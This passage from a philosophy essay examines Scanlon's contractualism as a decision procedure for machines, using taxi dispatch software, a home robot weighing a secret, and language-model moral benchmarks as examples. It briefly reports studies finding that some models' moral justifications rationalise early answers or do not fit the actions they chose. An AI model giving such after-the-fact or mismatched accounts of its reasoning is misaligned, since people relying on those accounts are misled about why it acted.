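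That answer is harder to give about pollution. Scanlon now thinks that breaking an established rule that protects the ozone layer, for example, is wrong because people need some such rule to avoid a result that each of them has strong reason not to want, and this one is widely accepted and neither unfair nor unnecessarily burdensome. He does not think it is wrong because of the single act's effect, which is usually trivial. The reason against a principle that lets everyone do it is therefore very strong, even though the reason against the single act is tiny. A critic could still say that the polluter is simply being unfair, but we would then need to know which kinds of unfairness are serious enough to forbid. Asking how people would live under a principle that permitted them is at least one way to find out.

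### A claim that Scanlon withdrew

Stratton-Lake's defence depends on the claim that wrongness simply is rejectability, which Scanlon has since withdrawn. In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, Parfit quotes Scanlon as writing in 2004 that he should not have described contractualism as "an account of the property of moral wrongness", and that he could drop this without affecting the rest of his theory. Parfit explains that if "wrong" is just short for "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", then Scanlon's formula means only that acts disallowed by such a principle are disallowed by such a principle. A utilitarian could accept that without changing any of her moral views.

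Parfit thinks Scanlon should claim instead that when such a principle disallows an act, this *makes* the act wrong in other senses: it is blameworthy, it cannot be justified to others, and it gives the agent reason for remorse and others reason for indignation. Somebody could deny these claims, so they are not empty.

This change, however, lets Blackburn repeat his question, because if rejectability makes acts wrong, it is again a rival to cruelty as the explanation of their wrongness. Parfit answers that rejectability is a higher-level property under which we can group the more particular properties that make acts wrong. Suikkanen similarly argues in his book that cruelty makes torture wrong, and that contractualism explains why it can do so. Cruelty burdens people in a way that allows them to reject principles permitting it. This adds rather little to our understanding of what is bad about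 cruelty, since few people were in doubt about that. It explains more when we consider torture alongside breaking a promise and polluting the air, which seem to have little in common until we ask what it would be like to live under principles that permitted them.

It is not clear how much Scanlon has given up. In his 2025 paper, he still says that contractualism aims to give an account of what it is for an act to be right or wrong.

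One can also fairly ask whether anything in Scanlon's view is still contractual. Tamra Frei's 2008 article is titled *The redundancy objection, and why Scanlon is not a contractualist*. Nicholas Southwood, who defends a different version of contractualism, argues that the parties to Scanlon's imagined agreement have no authority to decide anything, because they only track reasons that existed before they met. Suikkanen accepts this point and says that the name may be misleading, as Scanlon has also come to think. If anything, this helps anyone designing a machine, since the machine only has to compare reasons rather than simulate a negotiation.

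### Grey's organ

Comparing the reasons in a case may be harder than seeing the right verdict. Parfit thought that Scanlon's theory would condemn Grey for keeping an organ that could give White many more years of life, along with anyone else who keeps something that would do another person much more good. Scanlon calls this requirement to give such things up the General Narrow Benefit Requirement. It is general because it covers money, time and energy as well as organs, and narrow because it counts only the effects of the particular act.

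Scanlon avoids the requirement by counting the wider effects of living under it, such as White's risk of having to pass the organ on. He compares anyone who overlooks these effects with the man in Kant's example who hopes to get a loan by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone were free to make such promises, nobody would lend money on a promise to repay. White likewise wants a rule that takes organs from the people who have them, but he also wants to keep the organ he gets under it.

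According to Scanlon, this inconsistency shows only that White stands to gain less than he thought, so we still have to judge whether the remaining gain is sufficient reason to reject a principle that lets Grey keep his organ. Scanlon admits that this comparison is unclear, yet almost everyone is sure that Grey may keep the organ.

We can test whether people's confidence comes from the comparison by changing the facts. Suppose surgeons could transplant each organ only once, so that White would be certain to keep it. He would then have a stronger objection, and only people's interest in secure possession of their own organs would count against it. Yet most people would probably be just as sure that Grey may keep his organ. Scanlon could reply that this interest was always enough by itself, but then we seem to be adjusting the comparison to fit the verdict.

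Scanlon answers the mismatch by asking critics for a better account. One candidate, which he attributes to Thomson, is that Grey's entitlement is a moral fact independent of the strength of anyone's personal reasons, though White would still want to know why he should accept it. Scanlon also considers that we may only be interpreting generally accepted standards, which we value because they protect us. Contractualism would then be an attempt to revise those standards so that everybody really had reason to accept them. He adds that the lack of clarity might even count in the theory's favour, because contractualism requires people to state the reasons their moral judgments depend on. If the balance of those reasons is unclear, that may not be a flaw in the theory.

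This is a reasonable defence of contractualism as an explanation. An explanation can be less certain than what it explains. People knew that dropped objects fall long before anyone had a theory of gravity they could trust. But the defence doesn't help someone trying to find out whether Grey may keep his organ, because they would have to reason from the explanation to the verdict, and the explanation is less certain.

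### What Scanlon adds to Ross's list of duties

The test has more to offer when the verdict is in doubt, as a comparison with Ross's theory shows. Ross called the duties on his list "prima facie". An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. When keeping a promise would mean failing to help someone, both duties apply, and we have to judge which is "more incumbent".

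Scanlon says that his schematic principles state the same thing as Ross's prima facie duties. A principle that promises normally bind, except in cases of serious need, leaves the final verdict open, as Ross's duties do. Scanlon differs from Ross in how he reaches that verdict. He asks whether people could reasonably reject a version of the principle that includes a certain exception, rather than which of two duties is stronger. The answer depends on how the exception would affect everyone's ability to rely on promises, as well as on the needs of the people in the particular case.

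One of Scanlon's examples is a promise to a dying person, which someone might later want to break for the sake of some important good. If we follow Ross, we judge whether the promise or the good seems weightier. Scanlon would have us ask whether people's reasons for wanting to be able to make promises that bind even after a death are sufficient, given the burdens such promises place on others. He allows that the answer may be unclear, but says this is exactly why the question seems difficult.

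Scanlon expects the complaint that he is only restating what people already think about promises, and replies that he is explaining why they should think it. Ross could consider the same effects on trust when he judges which duty is stronger, and Scanlon notes that his own account fits well with what Ross says about promising. So the gain from Scanlon's account is modest for familiar duties, but larger for cases that nobody had in mind when drawing up the list. Suppose the taxi firm's app sends customers an automatic message that their car should arrive at about nine. A follower of Ross would first have to decide whether this is a promise. Under Scanlon's principle, we would ask whether the message gives customers an assurance, and whether the firm has good reason to think that they want one and may rely on it. The firm could learn a good deal about that from how customers behave.

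### Which version matters to an agent that must find verdicts

The explanatory version of the objection makes little difference to the dispatch software. It can use the test regardless of whether rejectability is what wrongness consists in, one of the things that make acts wrong, or only a reliable sign of wrongness. But the objection means the firm should give Owen the facts behind the rejection: the other customer was bleeding badly, there was no other car, and the firm breaks bookings only in emergencies like this.

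The motivational version of the objection also isn't a problem for a program that carries out whatever verdict it reaches, because the program complies without any further reason. If its programmers entered "wrongness" as a consideration in addition to the injury, they would be counting the injury twice.

The practical version of the circularity objection is the one that matters, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it as a dilemma. The test is unusable for people who don't already know which acts are wrong and unnecessary for people who do. But we can often tell what an act does to people before we know whether it is wrong. Words like "cruel" obscure this because they describe an act and condemn it at the same time. Suikkanen proposes that only the descriptive part, such as severe physical or psychological damage, should count as a reason to reject a principle. Whether the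 act is wrong then depends on how that damage compares with other people's reasons for wanting to be free to cause it.

He also shows how a comparison can correct an initial objection that an extensive duty to help strangers would leave people with no life of their own. Taxes, welfare services and fire departments let people help a great deal without constant interruptions, so a more extensive duty is not necessarily more intrusive. Someone who consulted only their own sense of how much they owe to strangers could easily miss this.

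The practical objection is correct about torture. A machine that considered everybody's standpoint before deciding not to torture a baby would be wasting its time, and a flat prohibition would be safer. Suikkanen concedes something similar about any moral conviction that we could hardly imagine giving up. We can construct a version of contractualism to match it, but that version may tell us nothing new. He thinks theories are useful mainly for questions we cannot yet answer with confidence. Grey's case suggests a further condition, that comparing the reasons must be easier than seeing the verdict.

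Double booking may meet that condition. The firm could let its software confirm two customers for the same car in case one cancels. Usually one does and nobody is harmed, so it is hard to tell from a single booking whether the practice is wrong. But under a principle that allowed it, customers could put little trust in any confirmation, and would get only slightly cheaper fares in return. People with job interviews or hospital appointments could reasonably reject that principle. They would have much less to object to if the firm told them beforehand that a confirmed booking was only likely to be honored.

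## Who supplies the moral weights when the test is programmed

Most people can easily judge that a reliable booking matters more to a taxi firm's customers than a slightly cheaper fare. A program can make this judgment only if someone has written it in or given the program a way to reach it. The circularity and redundancy objections therefore raise the practical question of what someone must write into the program before it can identify which rejections are reasonable.

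Marcos-Vidal and colleagues had to specify in detail who supplies the moral weights, because their framework is formal enough for a machine to apply. They use a system called ASPIC+, in which a program builds arguments from premises and rules, then works out which ones survive attacks from other arguments.

### A home robot and a secret cigarette

In their example, a home robot has information that one person (here called Ines) has secretly smoked a cigarette. The robot is talking to another person, perhaps Ines's partner (here called Paul), and has to decide whether to tell him.

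The designer first enters facts that the program will treat as beyond dispute: the information belongs to Ines, Paul would receive it, and Ines has not consented. The designer also lists the values at stake, here privacy and autonomy. The program then needs a weight for how strongly each person thinks the information bears on each value. Ines has a 3 for privacy and a 2 for autonomy, while Paul has a 1 for privacy and a 2 for autonomy. The program discards reasons with weights below a threshold of 2 as too weak to count, so Paul's privacy drops out.

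Rules turn the remaining reasons into arguments:

1. If you own a piece of information and are not the one receiving it, you have a privacy concern.
2. If you have a privacy concern and the information is sensitive enough to you, that supports not telling.
3. If you own the information and have consented, rule 2 no longer applies.
4. If you would receive the information and your autonomy is at stake, that supports telling, because you could make better-informed choices.

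The program can build only two arguments about whether to tell Paul: one against, based on Ines's privacy, and one in favour, based on his autonomy. Ines's own autonomy passed the threshold, but no rule turns it into an argument, because she isn't receiving anything.

Each argument contains one moral reason and takes that reason's weight. It defeats an opposing argument if its weight is at least as great. Ines's argument has a weight of 3 and Paul's has a weight of 2, so hers defeats his, his doesn't defeat hers, and the robot stays silent. If Paul's sister also wanted to know, and her reason had a weight of 2, the robot would still stay silent, because the framework never adds reasons together.

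Only the first row of the table below comes from Marcos-Vidal and colleagues. The other rows are new calculations that apply their rules to different weights, with the threshold still at 2.

| Ines's privacy | Paul's autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Her argument defeats his, and the robot stays silent. |
| 2 | 3 | His argument defeats hers, and the robot tells him. |
| 2 | 2 | Each argument defeats the other, and there is no verdict. |
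| 1 | 2 | Her reason falls below the threshold, and the robot tells him. |

Swapping the two weights reverses the verdict. When they are equal, neither is lower, so both attacks succeed, and the program's cautious standard for accepting arguments leaves both of them out. A robot without a verdict would presumably say nothing, which is what Ines wanted. Whoever chose that default has therefore settled the case for her. (Ties are only one of the ways in which a verdict can go missing.)

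### Moral assumptions in the facts and the weights

The framework rules out the crudest kind of circularity. "Tell Paul" and "don't tell Paul" may appear only as the conclusions of arguments, so nobody can argue that the robot should keep quiet because telling would be wrong. This has the same effect as the deontic restriction. But moral assumptions can still enter elsewhere.

Some moral weights enter through the facts. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues say that the facts carry no moral weight of their own, yet they include among them that Ines *owns* the information about her cigarette, which sounds more like an entitlement. If she smoked it in the flat she shares with Paul, and Paul has asthma, he might say that the news is as much his as hers. If the designer agreed that it wasn't hers to withhold, her argument would disappear without anyone changing a weight. Scanlon would have people test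 that entitlement too, but this program never tests what the designer entered as a fact.

The weights are a bigger problem. They form only a ranking, so 3 just means "higher than 2", and a single ranking has to cover both Ines's concerns and Paul's. Somebody must therefore have decided that her interest in secrecy ranks above his interest in knowing. If Scanlon's doubts about measuring the strength of reasons are justified, the 3 and the 2 only record somebody's judgment that Ines should win and don't explain why she does.

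The example also assesses a single act, whereas Scanlon assesses principles. Many people would care less about this cigarette than about living with machines that might report on them. Ines's 3 would have to include that wider worry, because the framework doesn't calculate it anywhere else.

### Who could set the weights

Ines and Paul are the obvious people to ask for the weights, but Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that people could manipulate the outcome by misstating their preferences. If Paul learns that a 4 for autonomy gets him the information, he can claim a 4. Even an honest answer can fail Scanlon's requirement that reasons be generic, as it would if Ines gave a 3 only because she is unusually secretive.

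Designers could avoid both difficulties by giving weights to standpoints instead of individuals, with one weight for anybody whose secret a household machine holds and another for anybody who lives with that person. They would then have to decide how much weight each standpoint deserves, which is a moral judgment. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect that in practice designers would usually assign the weights, or the system would infer them from context. They also concede that the connection between their ranking of arguments and Scanlon's idea of reasonable rejection is still informal. The program can therefore show that Paul's argument has the lower number without showing that he could not reasonably reject a principle that leaves him uninformed. It also uses only the values that have been entered, so Paul's asthma will not affect the robot's decision unless someone adds health to the list.

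An earlier simulated cleaning robot, called Sweepy, combined predefined norms with user feedback. Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus (2025) described it in *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent*, which they presented at a workshop in October 2024. Their contractualism concerned the norms governing interactions between pairs of agents. Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral agents as relational systems*, had proposed a similar model, in which feedback also creates new norms and changes how relevant each norm is in different groups and relationships. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues consider their new framework more flexible, because it uses values instead of norms, and more faithful to Scanlon.

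Feedback saves the designer from guessing, but it shows only what the people who give it prefer. If a robot's owner is happy for it to vacuum at dawn, and the neighbour downstairs has no way to give it feedback, the robot will learn that vacuuming at dawn is fine.

Levine and colleagues suggest scoring an agreement by multiplying each person's gain compared with having no agreement. Suppose a rich landowner and a farmer can divide ten units of benefit. If both would have nothing without an agreement, the highest product comes from giving them five each. But if the landowner would have six anyway, the highest product comes from giving him eight and the farmer two. The formula contains no moral weights, but it builds the landowner's advantage into the result, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar argue in *The missing moral content in contractarian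 models* that explaining people's moral judgments about such unequal dealings requires principles of fairness that go beyond strategic self-interest.

### Asking a language model

A language model could supply the weights, or simply judge whether Paul could reasonably reject the principle. Its training data contains a vast number of human judgments about what is reasonable, so no designer would have to enter the weights. According to *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), three studies show that models' judgments of reasonableness can be a meaningful proxy for those of ordinary people in several areas of law. But the paper describes models as least suitable as arbiters when a legal test concerns what people should do rather than what they think. Scanlon's test is of this kind because it depends on what people have sufficient reason to reject, and most people might accept a principle that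 someone has excellent reason to reject.

A language model's moral weights come from everyone who wrote its training data and from the people who trained it afterwards, in proportions that nobody chose. The data also contains many moral verdicts. If it repeatedly includes the claim that betraying a secret is wrong, the model may reach that verdict about Ines first and then phrase it in Scanlon's vocabulary.

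In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) prompted one model, GPT-4.1 mini, to answer moral dilemmas as a follower of Scanlon and as a follower of each of four other approaches. Their benchmark consists of 218 dilemmas on which these personas disagreed. The contractualist persona took the opposite side from the utilitarian one in 84 of them, from the Kantian one in 46 and from the Aristotelian one in 12. The prompt therefore changed the model's verdicts as well as its wording. But the instructions required the model to answer yes or no before giving a short justification, so the justification can't have produced the answer.

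The order in which a model gives its answer and its reasons seems to affect its consistency. Lee and colleagues wrote two versions of each dilemma. In the home robot's case, one version would ask whether to tell Paul, and the other whether to stop a message that is about to tell him. A model that answers no to both keeps the secret in one version and reveals it in the other. Eight models, answering without personas, did this in 30% of the dilemmas on average. The figure rose to 40% when they had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and fell to 21% when they had to state a moral principle first. Lee and colleagues suspect that reasoning given after an early answer may just rationalise it. But stating a principle first does not reliably help, since it raised the rate for one small model from 49% to 90%.

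*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) gives another, more general reason for suspicion. It found that 13 language models nearly always justified themselves in the style psychologists associate with the most mature moral reasoning, and that some models' justifications did not fit the actions they chose.

### A test for restated verdicts

Hieronymi thinks that people can judge whether a principle is rejectable without first judging the acts it forbids. An experiment could test whether a language model can do the same. Checking that the model's judgments about rejection agree with its judgments about wrongness would not be enough, because the two should often agree if contractualism is true, and would also agree if the model were only restating its judgments about wrongness.

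The experimenters would need to separate the two judgments and then try to move them apart. In one session, the model would see only the standpoints and a few possible rules for household robots. It would rate how strongly someone in each standpoint could object to living under each rule, without hearing about Ines or being asked what is wrong. In a separate session, it would hear about Ines and say whether telling Paul would be wrong. The experimenters would then repeat both sessions with two kinds of change:

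- **Changed burdens:** People can easily switch the robot off, or they can't and have become guarded in their own homes. The description contains no moral vocabulary.
- **Changed moral wording:** The description calls disclosure a "betrayal", or mentions that an ethics panel has condemned it. The burdens stay the same.

The model is comparing objections if the ratings change with the burdens and not with the wording, and restating verdicts if the reverse is true. Many models would probably do some of each, and the experiment would measure how much of each.

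The cases would have to be unfamiliar, because a model might recognise a famous dilemma and recall the usual answer. It would also help to set aside runs in which the model commits to a verdict too early. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts a commitment as early if the model reaches its verdict in the first third of its analysis, before it has properly examined the other side.

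The experimenters could also test the redundancy objection by turning the ratings into verdicts, using a framework like that of Marcos-Vidal and colleagues. They would then check whether these verdicts match people's considered judgments about new cases better than the model's direct answers do. If they don't, asking about rejection has not improved the verdicts.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest is probably the one by Levine and colleagues, who gave models cases in which breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to apply rules often got these cases wrong, whereas models told to simulate a negotiation between the affected people got nearly all of them right. This suggests that considering each person's interests can change a model's answer. But the researchers had defined the correct answers by mutual benefit, which the negotiation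 prompt also told the models to maximise. They did not ask separately about rejection and wrongness.

Other studies measure whether a model sounds like a contractualist. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts in moral philosophy listed points that good reasoning under a given theory should include or avoid. Models told to reason as followers of Scanlon scored between 41% and 72%, but a model could make all the right points after settling on its verdict. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) bases one measure on Scanlon's idea that we owe justification to particular people. It counts how often a model uses other agents' names or refers to their circumstances, which skilled flattery would also do.

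Even a model that passed the proposed test might be relying on moral assumptions. Its high rating of Ines's objection, for example, might depend on the assumption that people are entitled to their secrets. Passing would show only that the rating does not repeat a verdict about the act, which is all Hieronymi thinks a contractualist needs.

### Weights that people can dispute

Defenders of explicit weights can grant that the test is circular and still say it is useful, because it shows people which weight they disagree about, even if they never settle the disagreement. Suppose Paul finds out about the cigarette and wants to know why the robot kept it from him. He can read that Ines's privacy had a weight of 3 and his autonomy a weight of 2. He might reply that his weight should also have been 3, because he was about to sign an insurance form stating that nobody in the household smokes. Anyone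 can work out that this change would have produced a tie.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that when people use a language model to organise and compare perspectives, those affected must be able to correct how it represents them and contest its weighting. That is much easier when the weighting is written down than when there is only a verdict. A language model can list weights on request, but those weights may have had nothing to do with its answer.

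The same could be true of weights that a person entered. If the designer first decided that the robot should keep quiet and then typed in a 3 and a 2, Paul is disputing numbers that played no part in the decision. Reusing a weight chosen to suit one case should give strange results in others and so expose the problem, but this framework gives every combination of person, value and fact its own weight. The 3 for Ines's cigarette puts no limit on the weight for her unpaid parking fine, so the designer can choose a convenient number each time. To prevent that, the designer would have to set one weight for a whole class of secrets, publish it, and keep it even when it gave an unwelcome result.

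## When no principle survives, or too many do

A designer can publish the weights a machine gives to different reasons, keep to them, and still find that the machine reaches no verdict. This happened to the home robot when Ines's reason and Paul's had equal weights. Scanlon's own test can also fail to give a verdict, with or without a tie. It may leave several conflicting principles that nobody could reasonably reject, or none.

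### Three reasons for a missing answer

Suppose the taxi firm wants to know whether its software may cancel a confirmed booking to take someone with a sprained wrist to hospital. The answer might simply be unknown. It could depend on how many customers would stop trusting their bookings, which the firm could find out by trying the policy in one town for a month.

There might also be no fact about whether the injured person has sufficient reason to reject a rule against cancelling, even if the firm knew every effect on every customer. A longer trial would not resolve this indeterminacy.

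Or the firm's instructions might be at fault. For example, they might require the software to discard any principle that burdens one person "much more" than an alternative would burden anyone, without specifying how much more. Two competent programmers could then write programs that discard different principles. The firm can fix this by rewording the instructions, though it will need a reason to prefer one wording to another.

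Scanlon allows in his 2025 paper that some moral questions may have no determinate answer, meaning that the facts about reasons may have gaps. If morality has gaps too, this is not a defect in the theory, since a theory that filled them would be mistaken. But Scanlon also describes many comparisons as "unclear", including those that set the limits of duties to help people, and this could mean either that the answer is unknown or that there isn't one.

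Indeterminacy is also different from having a free choice. Mira has sufficient reason to accept a rule that redistributes organs and sufficient reason to refuse it, and both of those facts can be determinate.

### When a survivor is guaranteed

We can work out when the test fails by stating it more formally. This formalization is new but builds on Suikkanen's procedure, which looks for the principle whose strongest individual objection is weakest. Suppose an airport has three possible rules for routing its night flights, and three people live under the flight paths. The numbers show how heavily each rule would burden each person.

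| Rule | Asha | Ben | Cleo | Greatest burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| P2 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| P3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

Asha can reject P1, because she would bear 9 and under P2 nobody would bear more than 5. Cleo can reject P3, because she would bear 6. Ben has the most to complain of under P2, but P1 would put 9 on Asha and P3 would put 6 on Cleo, so he has no alternative that treats everyone better than P2 treats him. P2 alone survives. (Someone who added up the burdens would find P1 and P2 equally good, with a total of 11 each.)

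The same reasoning works for any finite list of principles, provided that we can rank every burden against every other. For at least one principle, the heaviest burden it puts on anyone is no heavier than the heaviest burden under any other. Nobody can reject that principle, because every alternative would put at least as heavy a burden on someone. So at least one principle always survives, and more than one survives only if there is a tie.

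The list of candidate principles has to be finite because otherwise there might always be a slightly better one. Suppose a clinic must leave some time between two injections, any gap, however short, makes the second one safe, and patients always prefer a shorter wait. Patients can reject any waiting time in favour of half that time, so no rule survives. In practice the clinic could round to the nearest minute, since nobody has a serious complaint about a few seconds.

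The ranking of burdens also must not be circular. If humiliation were worse than pain, pain worse than confinement, and confinement worse than humiliation, then three principles that each imposed a different one of these burdens would all be rejected.

Suikkanen proposes to break ties by asking which principle gives fewer people the most serious objection, then comparing the second most serious objections, and so on until one principle is left. (Whether contractualists may count people in this way is disputed.) But this procedure can leave more than one principle. If one flight rule imposed burdens of 5, 2 and 1 on Asha, Ben and Cleo respectively, and another imposed 1, 5 and 2, the two would match at every step. They differ only in who bears which burden, which the procedure ignores.

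### Burdens that are much greater, or incomparable

The argument that at least one principle always survives does not distinguish between two rules for rejecting principles. Under a lenient rule, a person can reject a principle only if some alternative would give everyone a lighter burden than the principle gives that person. Under a strict rule, a person can reject a principle unless every alternative would give somebody a burden at least as heavy as that person's. When the ranking of burdens is complete, the two rules give the same results, because a burden that isn't lighter must be at least as heavy.

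They give different results once small differences stop counting. Parfit's Greater Burden Claim refers to a "much greater" burden, so suppose that only a gap of 2 or more qualifies. If an objector must show that everyone would do much better under an alternative than the objector does under the principle, Asha can still reject P1. Cleo can no longer reject P3, because her burden of 6 under it is only slightly worse than Ben's 5 under P2, so P2 and P3 both survive.

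Parfit's sentence, however, is about when it is *unreasonable* to reject a principle, which is when every alternative would impose a much greater burden on others. If that is the only limit on rejection, Ben can reject P2, because P3 would put only 6 on Cleo, which is not much more than his 5. Cleo can reject P3 and Asha can reject P1, so no principle survives, even though the numbers and the margin are the same as before.

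Some burdens may not be comparable at all. Suppose Dana carries a painful but nonfatal illness without having symptoms. Quarantine would confine her for three weeks. Without it, Eli would catch the illness and spend three weeks in pain. Suppose also that neither burden is heavier and that they aren't equal. Under the lenient rule, neither person can reject the principle that burdens them, because the other's burden isn't lighter, so both quarantine and free movement survive. Under the strict rule, each person can reject that principle, because the other's burden isn't at least as heavy, so neither principle survives.

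It is hard to be sure that two burdens are incomparable. If Dana's and Eli's burdens were exactly equal, an extra day of quarantine for Dana would make her burden heavier than his. If the extra day doesn't change our judgment, the burdens are probably not equal, but they could still be comparable in a way nobody has worked out.

Contractualists have not settled on either rule. Scanlon's definition suggests the lenient one, since people can reject a principle only if they have sufficient reason to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes reasonable people as withdrawing an objection when they see that someone else's reason is "more pressing". That suggests the strict rule, because Dana will never see that Eli's objection is stronger, so hers stands.

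Even without a comparison of pain and confinement, we can draw some conclusions by supposing first that one is worse and then that the other is. Quarantine survives if pain is worse, and free movement survives if confinement is worse. But a six-week quarantine fails in both cases when three weeks would do, so we can reject it without making the comparison. Philosophers treat vague words in a similar way. They count a man with no hair as bald because he is bald wherever we draw the line.

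Scanlon points out that contractualism needs only a partial ordering of reasons. It needs yes-or-no answers about whether a given reason is sufficient against certain others, whereas utilitarianism needs amounts of happiness that we can compare between people. A designer therefore doesn't have to invent most of the numbers in the airport example. But a partial ordering may not settle the case of Dana and Eli, which is where the lenient and strict rules disagree.

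### Every act wrong, or none

If every principle can reasonably be rejected, it is not obvious what contractualism implies about any particular act. Scanlon has defined an act as wrong if any principle that permitted it could reasonably be rejected, and also as wrong if any principle that nobody could reasonably reject would disallow it. He treated these definitions as equivalent in his 1998 book, and they are if "any" means "every" in both. But the second can naturally be read as saying that *some* unrejectable principle disallows the act, which is the version McNaughton and Rawling preferred. On that reading, the two definitions agree only when the unrejectable principles agree about the act.

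| Surviving principles | Every principle that permits the act is rejectable | Some unrejectable principle forbids the act |
|---|---|---|
| One, which forbids the act | Wrong | Wrong |
| Two, one permitting the act and one forbidding it | Not wrong | Wrong |
| None | Wrong | Not wrong |

If two principles survive, the first definition is more permissive than the second. If none survives, the first makes every act wrong, while the second makes no act wrong. Suikkanen instead says an act is wrong if *the* set of principles no one could reasonably reject forbids it, which assumes there is exactly one such set.

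If no quarantine principle survives, it hardly follows that doctors act wrongly both by confining Dana and by letting her go, or that they may torture her. The second conclusion is hard to avoid because Scanlon's 1998 formula refers to whole sets of principles. Suppose that every complete set has to include some rule about quarantine, and that Dana or Eli can reject each of those rules. Then no complete set survives, and neither does the ban on torture. The obvious repair is to hold other principles fixed, as Scanlon does anyway when he assesses a single principle, and to treat the deadlock as a gap in one area that leaves the ban on torture in place.

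In his 2025 paper, Scanlon keeps the definition under which an empty list would make everything wrong. He also mentions a darker possibility, that the aspiration to make morality justifiable to everyone cannot be fulfilled. That seems a better description of an empty list than either verdict. It means people have failed to find terms they can all justify to each other, which doesn't show that everything they might do is wrong.

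### Nagel's rich and poor

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel suspected that politics is in this position. In his 1991 book *Equality and Partiality*, he argues that a state's power over its citizens is legitimate only if it rests on principles that no one could reasonably reject. According to Cohen's (1993) review, also titled *Equality and Partiality*, a legitimate system must leave nobody able to complain either that it gives their interests too little weight or that it demands too much of them. Nagel traces these complaints to two standpoints within each person. We can all see that everybody's life matters equally, and we are all reasonably attached to our own.

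Nagel doubts that we can now conceive of an arrangement that neither the poor nor the rich could reasonably reject. The poor could reasonably reject a society that guarantees them a decent minimum while others live far above it, and the rich could reasonably reject the sacrifices that greater equality would require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the poor can reject any scheme that gives them less than 40 units and the rich can reject any scheme that takes more than 25 from them, so that no transfer is acceptable to both.

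Contractualists can object that rejecting a principle always involves a comparison, which those thresholds leave out. In *Contractualism and Poverty Relief*, Gilabert (2007) uses slavery as an example. Anyone who rejects a principle that allows slavery endorses one that forbids it, and claims that the objections to allowing slavery are stronger than the objections to forbidding it. So the rich can't simply say that losing 30 is too much; they have to show that it is worse for them than receiving only 25 would be for the poor. Gilabert applies this reasoning to a tax that would relieve extreme poverty. The tax would limit what rich people can do with their income, but millions of people depend on such help to survive, so the rich could not reasonably reject the tax.

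According to Cohen, Nagel himself thought that we have to justify every arrangement by comparing it with every other real possibility. A defender of Nagel could say that the deadlock returns if people may give extra weight to their own side. Suppose low taxes would put a burden of 8 on the poor and high taxes a burden of 5 on the rich. An impartial comparison favours high taxes. But if everyone may count their own burdens double, the rich weigh their 10 against 8 and reject high taxes, while the poor weigh their 16 against 5 and reject low ones.

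The disagreement is therefore about where partiality enters. Scanlon requires similar reasons of different people to count equally, so a rich person's attachment to her own projects can increase the burden she would bear, but it doesn't entitle her to discount the burdens of others. Gilabert's treatment of very demanding principles fits this, since people can reject a duty never to favour one's own interests on the impartial ground that it would disrupt everyone's projects and relationships. The comparative reply therefore seems to succeed on Scanlon's version of the test. It doesn't show that rich people will in fact accept the result, which matters more to Nagel, who wants institutions that people can be motivated to support.

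The reply also changes what it means for a principle to survive. Gilabert at one point calls a principle the "least rejectable" of those available, but such a principle may leave somebody very badly off. We can tell that person that every alternative would have been at least as bad for someone, but they still have a serious complaint.

Which principle is least rejectable also depends on which alternatives are considered. Gilabert imagines two equally rich people who should each pay $365 for a year of one Malawian's HIV treatment. One of them refuses. Under a principle of fair shares, the other may pay for one patient and let the second die. The second patient can reject this principle in favour of one that makes the willing donor pay twice. But if the alternatives include an enforced tax on both donors, the willing donor can reject paying twice, because the tax would save both patients more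 fairly. Gilabert still accepts the more demanding duty when no such scheme exists. A program given only the first two principles would select the one that makes the willing donor pay twice, and its output would not show that a better option was missing.

### How finely to describe a principle

Even when the list of policies is complete, which principles survive can depend on how detailed they are. The taxi firm might consider a broad principle that lets it break bookings only in emergencies, or a detailed one that lets it break a booking for someone with a sprained wrist if the booked customer is only going shopping and has an hour's notice. The detailed principle may suit that case better. But Murphy's *Nonlegislative Justification* quotes Scanlon as saying that finer-grained principles create more uncertainty and require people to gather more information. With enough exceptions, customers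 might no longer know whether they could rely on a booking.

Murphy thinks these are a lawmaker's worries and have no place here. When Ruth explains to Owen why she left him without a lift, what matters is whether her reasons are good enough in circumstances like these, given his reasons to object. Her principle can be as complicated as the case requires, and it seems irrelevant that other people might find it hard to remember. So two contractualists who agree about every burden in a case may still disagree about the verdict, because one wants a principle for this kind of case and the other wants one that everybody could use.

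Murphy's objection is convincing about Ruth, but less so about the firm. He says that lawmakers can consider the effects of general compliance because enforcement and acceptance make it likely, while someone reasoning about morality has no right to assume any particular level of compliance. The firm does have that right about its own cars, since every car will follow whatever rule the firm writes. Thousands of customers will also have to plan around that rule.

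Principles that mention what other people do raise a further difficulty. Salomon (2024), in *Maxim and Principle Contractualism*, describes an imaginary world in which few people give to charity and resentful charities use the money they get to cause harm. If everyone who could afford it gave, poverty would end. A simple principle that requires comfortable people to give therefore survives the test, although giving in that world would do more harm than good. Salomon considers adding an exception that forbids giving where it isn't customary, but argues that the poor could reject this version because they would be much better off if everyone accepted the simple one. The test therefore favors the simple principle, which wrongly requires people in that world to give.

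The version with the exception may be even less settled than Salomon suggests. If everyone accepted it, they would all go on giving if giving were already customary, but nobody would start if it were not. So we can't say what burdens its general acceptance would impose until we know whether giving is already customary.

### Exceptions left to judgment

Scanlon deliberately leaves his schematic principles open to several answers. His full principle about promises, which Salomon quotes, has six conditions about what the two parties intend, know and want. It then makes an exception for "some special justification" without describing what would qualify. Most of the detail concerns whether someone has made a promise, but Ruth and Owen would agree on that and dispute the exception.

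The same is true of his principle of rescue, which requires people to prevent something very bad if they can do so at a slight or even moderate sacrifice. Gilabert notes that Scanlon gives no measure of "slight" or "moderate" and leaves this to judgment in each context. Scanlon adds that stronger principles may demand more, but does not propose one.

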